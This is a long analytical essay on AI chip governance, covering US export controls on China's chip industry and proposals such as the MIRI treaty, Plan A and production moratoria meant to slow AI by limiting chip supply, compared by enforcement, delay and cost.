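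Most of the tools needed to bond two layers together fall outside the export controls, which may be one reason Huawei chose this route. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of bonding machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. The controls cover more of the equipment needed for higher yields and for three or more layers. Controls on particular machines move investment towards the machines they leave out, as the gap between older and newer immersion tools also shows.

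### Holding China back or speeding it up

McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that how far Huawei trails Nvidia is evidence that the controls work. In late 2025 he calculated that even if Huawei made 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, it would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in the first year and 2% in the second. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, with just under 4% of Nvidia's computing power, so his forecast has held up well so far. He also expected the best American chips, then five times as powerful as Huawei's, to be 17 times as powerful by 2027, and Epoch AI gives nearly the same figure.

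Huawei's output is falling as a share of Nvidia's, but that reflects Nvidia's growth as much as Huawei's difficulties. Huawei's production nearly doubled in 2026. Epoch AI expects the production that uses only Chinese HBM to grow from about 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 to around a million in 2028, which would reduce Nvidia's lead from almost 200-fold to 100-fold. So McGuire can be right that total output is falling behind while the part China makes without foreign memory is catching up, and that part matters more for a control meant to last a decade.

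It is also unclear how much the gap in compute holds back Chinese AI. The Institute for Progress estimates that American models are about eight months ahead in capabilities, despite the tenfold advantage in compute. It credits distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a better one, for much of China's ability to keep up.

The argument against controls is that they give China a reason to build what it would otherwise buy. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that the MATCH Act would speed up Chinese development of competing technology (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML has an interest in saying so because it would lose sales under the Act, but there is independent evidence that China is trying to build its own tools. SiCarrier, a toolmaker that Huawei set up to copy foreign machines,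 has raised $2.8 billion. Chinese AI companies that cannot get enough Nvidia chips also have more reason to improve the software for Huawei's Ascend chips, which is years behind Nvidia's. DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese developers, tried to train a model on Ascend chips and had to return to Nvidia, even with help from Huawei's engineers.

American Compass replies that China would pursue self-sufficiency anyway, and that selling it tools only helps it learn. It points to solar panels, electric vehicles and telecommunications, where foreign companies entered the Chinese market and then lost their lead to local rivals. Purchases since 2022 partly support this argument, because Chinese fabs bought foreign tools whenever they could and used them to expand. But those purchases also weaken it slightly, because a fab full of ASML machines has less need for Chinese ones. The controls have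 probably reduced China's output for now and increased its effort to replace foreign suppliers, so their overall effect depends on how long the competition lasts.

### Patel's long race

Patel thinks a short race favours the United States and a long one could favour China. If AI soon earns high returns, American companies can reinvest them in more compute, which China cannot match. If the returns disappoint or come late, China has time to build a complete domestic supply chain. Patel is optimistic that China will greatly increase production over five to ten years, but says that forecasts for 2035 have very large errors.

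In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, China reaches 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2030 and uses 30% of them for HBM, so Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. Nvidia may make nearly 100 million in 2028. Suppose Huawei made 15 million in 2030 and doubled its output every year after that, while Nvidia's grew 1.5-fold a year from 2028. Huawei would overtake Nvidia in 2040, but both companies would then be making more than 12 billion H100-equivalents a year, so these growth rates could hardly last that long. If Nvidia's output instead stayed at 100 million, for example under a limit that China had not joined, Huawei would overtake it in 2033.

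Patel's view is therefore compatible with McGuire's figures, which end in 2027. It conflicts more with the claim that China can never catch up, but nobody has good evidence for that claim.

### Evidence that would decide between them

Huawei's production in 2027 will be a better test of the controls than its production in any year so far, because its stocks of TSMC dies and foreign HBM should have run out. If production falls back towards what Chinese HBM can support, the controls are limiting it. If Huawei makes several million chips and independent teardowns find Chinese logic and memory inside, the controls are failing. Without the teardowns, high production might just be the result of increased smuggling.

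China was already spending heavily on toolmaking before 2022, so total spending cannot show whether controls speed up self-sufficiency. Comparing different kinds of tool would be more useful. If Chinese suppliers gained market share fastest in the categories that each rule restricted, soon after it took effect, the controls probably caused much of the gain. Similar progress in unrestricted categories would support American Compass's view. The Chinese toolmaker Naura provided one example in March 2026, when it introduced its own bonding machine although foreign ones were still available. But its customers may have feared that controls were coming.

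The most important sign of China's long-term progress in chipmaking tools would be a Chinese immersion tool making 7 nm chips in volume, with yields close to those from ASML's machines. ASML's own history with EUV suggests that a working prototype would mean much less. A ban on servicing ASML's machines in China would show sooner whether the country's installed capacity depends on continued foreign help. A fall in SMIC's output within a year would show that it does. If output held steady, Chinese engineers would have learned to maintain the machines, and a control could then do little about the capacity already there.

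## Proposals to slow AI by limiting chip production, and the objections

The export controls on China leave the rest of the world free to build fabs, whereas proposals to slow AI globally would bind all countries. Supporters of these proposals disagree about whether to limit chipmaking tools, chips or the use of chips, partly because they make different assumptions about how long chips last.

### From brain emulation to a ban on new AI chips

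Proposals to limit chip production predate the current AI boom. In *Slowing Moore's Law*, Gwern Branwen (2012) argued that governments could delay whole brain emulation, the simulation of a human brain in software, by regulating fabs. Estimates of the computing power needed ranged from 10¹⁸ to 10⁴³ operations a second, so emulation depended on chips continuing to improve. Branwen thought that AI designed from scratch might need far less computing power if someone found efficient algorithms. Limiting fabs would therefore make this kind of AI more likely to arrive before emulation, which is close to the opposite of what later proposals are meant to achieve.

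Fabs were an attractive target because they had become so expensive. A new one cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion in 2010, and TSMC was planning one for $26 billion. Twenty companies could manufacture at 130 nm but only five at 22 or 20 nm. Branwen also answered the objection that regulation would push production into many small fabs, arguing that their chips would cost much more to make, which alone would slow progress. This argument doesn't depend on how long existing chips last, because none of them could run a brain emulation.

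A draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, would let member countries keep making AI chips under monitoring. Governments would normally approve sales of chips between members, but the draft makes no such presumption for chipmaking equipment. According to its notes, this is because AI chips last only a few years, whereas a factory can supply new ones for many, and a member might build up a supply chain and then withdraw.

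Suppose one treaty member buys a million H100s, another buys the tools to make a million a year, and both then leave the treaty. If a tenth of their chips retire each year, the first country has 590,000 left after five years. The second has 4.1 million and is still making more, provided it can maintain its tools without foreign help. Even if no chips retired, the second country would have five times as many as the first by then.

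In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, MIRI researchers Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) also propose a stricter plan, a "Chip Production Moratorium" that would pause the making of new AI chips worldwide. They reason that the hardware needed for dangerous AI may not exist yet, and cite forecasts that AI compute would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. Rival states could easily check that cutting-edge fabs had stopped, for example with satellite images and electricity data. The researchers think such a pause might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without limits on existing chips or on research.

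The effect of a pause in chip production depends much more on how many chips are in use when it begins than on how fast they wear out. The number in use nearly tripled in 2026. If production stopped completely and owners responded by keeping old chips in service, about three quarters of the stock could still be working three years later.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the MIRI proposal, would mainly limit training, by banning runs above 10²⁴ operations. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. At a quarter of their peak speed, 16 H100s would need about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations with 8-bit numbers, or about eight years with 16-bit numbers. Factories could keep making AI chips, but governments would track each one, so the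 agreement doesn't rely on old chips going out of use. Governments would, however, have to find the chips already in use, with the help of sales records, intelligence agencies, electricity data and whistleblowers.

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 but let compute grow, so the lifetime of a chip hardly matters. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the two governments would tell the few companies that design and make AI chips to supply only licensed customers, and would send inspectors to check. Every chip would go to an audited data centre. Companies would have to publish their research, and regulators would try to make most progress come from larger training runs, because algorithms spread too easily to contain.

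A staff member of Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, had worked on the scenario but preferred a variant called "Plan A*". It would let algorithms keep improving but heavily restrict the supply of compute. The staff member thought this restriction alone would gain 15 to 30 years in many possible futures. Someone who replied, apparently one of the scenario's authors, ranked the variant among about five plans that could compete with Plan A. Neither commenter explained the basis for the 15-to-30-year estimate.

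Another commenter asked why governments with so much political will would not dismantle the supply chain by destroying the fabs, the EUV tools, the equipment for making EUV tools and many of the existing GPUs. The commenter estimated that rebuilding it and training cutting-edge AI again would take 10 to 20 years. One author replied that the idea was plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but worried about secret projects.

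The scenario does include a full shutdown, called "Plan S". Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* reports that the authors don't recommend it because they expect such an agreement to be unstable and hard to get support for. Soares doubts that Plan A would work as written, but he hopes that trying it would produce enough evidence of danger to persuade world leaders to switch to a shutdown.

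### Better algorithms in place of chips

Even if chip production is limited, developers can get more out of the chips they have. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithms became about six times as efficient each year. According to Epoch AI, they compared the capabilities of frontier models with the compute used to train them, and estimated how much of the improvement came from more compute and how much from better software. At sixfold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁴, the ceiling in MIRI's agreement, about two and a half years from now.

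Kaplan considers algorithmic progress the main source of recent growth in capabilities. If that is correct, a capacity control would be much less effective. If algorithms did not improve, a strict rule from January 2027 would postpone a 2033 arrival of decisive AI by 7.1 years. If algorithms improved sixfold a year with or without the rule, the delay would be less than nine months.

But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

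software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Halving the compute available for research would slow software progress by 27%. METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli lowers this to under 50%, arguing that a company whose researchers become more productive will also give them more compute. He concludes that this favours rules that restrict research compute.

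The length of the delay depends mostly on how much the rule slows algorithmic progress. Suppose algorithms would improve sixfold a year without the rule, but only threefold a year under it from 2028. By 2033 they would be 32 times less efficient than without the rule, and the stock of chips would be 4.2 times smaller. Closing the combined 135-fold gap would take nearly four more years. The table gives results for other rates.

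| Algorithmic improvement per year under the rule | Delay to a 2033 arrival |
|---|---|
| 6-fold | 0.7 years |
| 4-fold | 2 years |
| 3-fold | 4 years |
| 2-fold | 8 years |
| 1.5-fold | 14 years |
| 1.2-fold | 26 years |

A rule of this kind would have to slow algorithmic progress to less than 1.5-fold a year to delay AI by 15 to 30 years. Greenblatt's formula suggests that if research kept the same share of the world's chips and the same amount of labour, the yearly gain would fall only to about 2.6-fold by 2033, and the delay would be about four years. The delay could be shorter if companies moved chips from customers to research, or longer if AI systems, which also need chips, did part of the research. Plan A* may still be right about 15 to 30 years, but a delay that long would require much stricter limits on compute than a stop to new tools.

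Smaller training runs could also slow algorithmic progress because some new methods help mainly at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Developers whose largest runs had stopped growing would miss later gains of this kind. Davidson expects this to make little difference to whether AI could rapidly improve itself without more chips, because companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months.

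A commenter on the Plan A scenario raised the more extreme possibility that researchers will find and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted penalties for spreading such knowledge. Another participant thought this unlikely because about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. If such an algorithm were published, limiting new fabs would not help.

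### Secret clusters and ordinary computers

A hidden cluster is more valuable when compute is scarce. The reply to the dismantling proposal gives the example of a secret project with 100,000 GPUs in 2040. Such a project would gain little under Plan A, where everyone else has far more compute, but it might be years ahead of everyone else in a world that had given up its chip factories.

The commenter answered that GPUs mostly break after about five years. The failure rates in Meta's training clusters, roughly 3% to 9% a year, suggest that a hidden cluster would last longer. At those rates, 62% to 86% of its GPUs would still work after five years, and 39% to 74% after ten. Ageing might raise the failure rate. The project couldn't easily buy replacements, but it could keep some chips switched off as spares. Detection seems a better safeguard than chip failure. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs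 about 150 megawatts, and the commenter put the chance that spies would find it at over 70%.

Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took no more than 10²⁶ operations, few enough to make detection harder. About 10,000 H100s running at a quarter of their peak 8-bit speed could perform that many in under eight months, using only 15 megawatts. Plan A lets companies publish their algorithms because it assumes that inspectors can watch every cluster large enough to use them. The LessWrong user backslashN wondered whether unmonitored clusters could already be dangerous. Another user concluded that secret projects would be easier than the scenario assumed and that the pause therefore could not last as long. Vladimir Nesov was less alarmed because he guessed that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 had needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that matching it would still take about 10²⁶ even with the better algorithms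 of 2026.

Phones and personal computers are a less likely substitute. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world. Nobody could use that many in secret. Slow connections and small memories also make a thousand weak chips much less useful than their combined speed suggests. The largest successful training run across scattered locations reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used AI chips.

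The 5–10% estimate would soon fall, though. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, reaching the same capability two years later would take less than 0.3% of those devices. Plan A would consider taxing consumer chips, or redesigning them so that they can't train AI, if production were on course to double. At current growth rates, consumer computing power would double in the mid-2030s. A freeze on all advanced fabs would also slow that growth, but a ban on AI chips alone would not.

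### Leaving the agreement

Any country can leave a treaty, so how quickly it could then catch up matters. Capacity controls have an advantage here, because a country that leaves has to wait years for new tools or fabs to raise its output. A production cap gives other countries much less warning, since the fabs still have all their tools and could return to full output within months.

A country can shorten the wait by preparing while it is still a member. It could expand ordinary chip production, which a rule aimed only at AI chips would allow, and convert the lines later. The draft treaty's stricter rules on equipment address this, but they burden members that want chip factories for other purposes. A country that never joins can build its own supply chain, as China is trying to do under the export controls.

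Supporters of dismantling expect mutual fear of AI to hold the agreement together. One commenter objected that this fear would only lead countries to set a lower limit, and that each could still gain an advantage by exceeding it. Another replied that countries sometimes keep their commitments even when breaking them would benefit them. In either case, the agreement is more likely to hold if dismantling is slow to reverse, since a government gains less by cheating if it must wait years for the chips.

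### What builds up under each limit

A limit can make AI development faster after it ends if compute or knowledge accumulates while it is in force. Tom Davidson raises this objection to Plan A in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. In the Plan A scenario, compute grows about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033, and about 100-fold again by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would be 25 times as fast as it would have been in 2030. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times as fast, and a year of progress could take less than a day.

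The 600-fold figure is probably too high. A reply to the LessWrong version of the essay, *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, points out that research depends on more than compute. If an experiment takes a week to produce a result, more chips won't necessarily shorten the wait. But even a much smaller speed-up would leave governments little time to react.

Plan A proposes to deter breaches by making them ruinous. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of Chinese weapons, and China would put its own in Canada. Each side could destroy the other's compute if it detected cheating. Davidson doubts that a government would carry out such an attack, because the cheater could destroy its data centres in return. To prevent quick rebuilding, the two sides would also have to destroy each other's fabs and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy.

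He leans towards the opposite policy, which would ban new compute and fab construction and let capabilities grow slowly through better software. Under the strict 2027 rule, the compute stock would grow about eightfold from 2028 to 2035. The AI Futures Project estimates that this growth would make an intelligence explosion a little over four times as fast. Plan A's compute growth would make it 25 times as fast in three years.

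Davidson also argues that advancing software before hardware keeps more options open. If governments later decided that larger models were safer, they could build more data centres, although this would take time. If they expanded hardware first and changed their minds, they would have to destroy data centres and fabs that people had come to depend on.

Limiting chip production has its own dangers. Developers with little compute might turn to models that reason in numbers no human can read, instead of large models that reason in text people can check. Software also leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does. While the limit was in place, researchers could publish ideas that needed more compute than anyone had, and developers could use those ideas as soon as new chips arrived after it ended. The lead time for fabs would spread the resulting progress over years, unless governments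 had left factories idle or stored chips.

### Chips for everyone else

Branwen accepted that regulating fabs would keep computing more expensive, especially for small embedded devices and for poorer countries, and wrote that "any delay in economic growth also kills". The loss to other industries depends on the kind of limit.

If AI took about 35% of advanced logic wafers in 2026, a ban on making AI chips could increase the supply for phones, PCs and other products by up to about half. Controls on new fabrication capacity would have the opposite effect, because AI companies could still outbid phone makers for wafers. If AI companies raised their share of a fixed supply from 35% to 50%, everyone else would have 23% fewer wafers. The same would happen with memory.

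According to the notes to the draft treaty, the limits should do little harm to other products, because inspectors can recognise AI chips by their HBM and their specialised circuits for matrix multiplication. But chip designers could get around a narrow definition of an AI chip. Huawei, for example, already makes one without HBM. A broader definition would cover more of these chips, but also some ordinary graphics cards.

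Dismantling the supply chain would do the most damage. The person who proposed it guessed that investors would lose at most twice as much as under Plan A, because Plan A would also end the rapid growth that share prices assume. Another commenter objected that postponing enormous growth by a century is more than twice as bad as postponing it by a decade. Under Plan A, the economy would still grow quickly during the ten-year delay. The objection also applies to a long capacity control, if AI would otherwise have been safe and useful.

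### Power over the supply

Whoever decides how many AI chips are made, or who gets them, could misuse that power. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, an essay by an expert who advised the American government on chip export controls, warns that strict control of the world's compute could help create a permanent authoritarian society. The essay rejects supporters' frequent comparison of AI chips to uranium because uranium has only two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can monitor it without monitoring everyone who uses the electricity. AI chips have many legitimate uses. The writer spent months looking for a way to detect only dangerous uses while protecting other users' privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

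Astral Codex Ten replies that governments already regulate drugs such as Xanax in much the same way, with registered factories, inspections and records of who buys what. There are fewer AI chip factories than drug factories, and larger companies own them. The blog argues that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of regulatory burden among American industries. Hardly anyone called it dystopian when the Trump administration required chipmakers to check the identity and security of some customers in January 2026.

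The comparison works well for inspecting factories but less well for monitoring what people compute. A pharmacy records a sale and doesn't monitor the patient afterward, while an inspector enforcing a limit on training has to keep monitoring the chip. A limit on fabrication capacity avoids most of this intrusion because it doesn't require anyone to know what a chip is doing.

A freeze on new fabrication capacity could concentrate power. Five companies own most of the world's AI compute, and a freeze would protect them from new competitors while raising the value of what they own. Governments would also decide which fabs may expand and which requests for replacement tools to approve. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) describes the narrow chip supply chain as a useful source of leverage, but raises the concern that many international limits would centralise AI development.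 Plan A would give other countries a share of the compute to prevent this. A plan built only on capacity controls would need a similar rule for dividing up the chips.

### Comparing the controls

Controls on new capacity are slow to take effect and to reverse. The table compares them with the main alternatives, using the lead times from earlier sections.

| Control | First effect on training | What inspectors must check | Recovery after the control ends | Main cost |
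|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on new fabs or tools | 1.3 to 6.2 years | Building sites and tool deliveries | About 2 to 5 years | Fewer chips for all industries |
| Ban on making AI chips | 9 to 14 months | What working fabs make | Months, if the tools remain | Lost AI services |
| Limit on chip sales | Under a year, for excluded buyers | Buyers, resellers and borders | Weeks to months | Smuggling and new rival suppliers |
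| Limit on training runs | Immediate | Work inside data centres | Immediate | Less privacy and commercial secrecy |

Barnett and colleagues rate how ready the technology is for each kind of check. Detecting new fabs and confirming that a fab has closed get the highest rating. Inspecting working fabs to see how many chips they make, or which designs, gets a medium rating. This is a reason to prefer simple rules such as "no new fabs" to production quotas. Monitoring a data centre as a whole also gets the highest rating, but monitoring through software or features built into the chips gets the lowest. Governments could therefore switch off a cluster today more easily than let it run and verify that it was doing only permitted work.

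Monitoring data centres looks affordable. In a summary of Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox write that about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that companies could declare, and that the initial monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion. That is around 1% of yearly AI capital spending. The remaining 1% of compute is the harder problem. If the total stock were 45 million H100-equivalents, this 1% would be 450,000, enough for many training runs of 10²⁶ operations.

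Sales limits are the hardest to enforce for long, because chips are small and valuable. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a sales ban works like a large tax and that chips will end up with whoever can earn the most from them. A commenter replied that such a tax can still have a large effect. Russia kept selling oil under sanctions, but it had to accept $15 to $20 less per barrel. A partial barrier may be enough to hold back one country, but it does little to slow AI worldwide, since the chips that one buyer can't get go to another.

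### Why several plans combine them

A limit on training runs can start immediately, but it becomes harder to enforce as the number of chips grows and better algorithms reduce the number needed for a run. A capacity control slows the growth in the number of chips but has little effect in its first year or two. If both begin together, the training limit applies during the years before the capacity control takes effect, and the capacity control later leaves inspectors with fewer chips to monitor than they would otherwise have.

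Neither stops algorithms from improving, which is why Scher and colleagues also want to ban some AI research. They allow for changes to the training limit. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, regulators would have to lower it from 10²⁴ operations to about 5 × 10²¹ after three years to keep the best permitted model equally capable. That is below the level at which runs currently require approval, so inspectors would have far more work. If algorithms improved more slowly, the limit could stay higher for longer.

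A research ban would be the hardest part to enforce, because ideas don't need physical infrastructure. Barnett and colleagues suggest tracking key researchers and monitoring their computers, which would intrude on people far more than inspecting fabs does. A government would need to rely less on such measures if researchers had less compute for experiments, so a capacity control could help, but only if it came early enough to keep research compute scarce.
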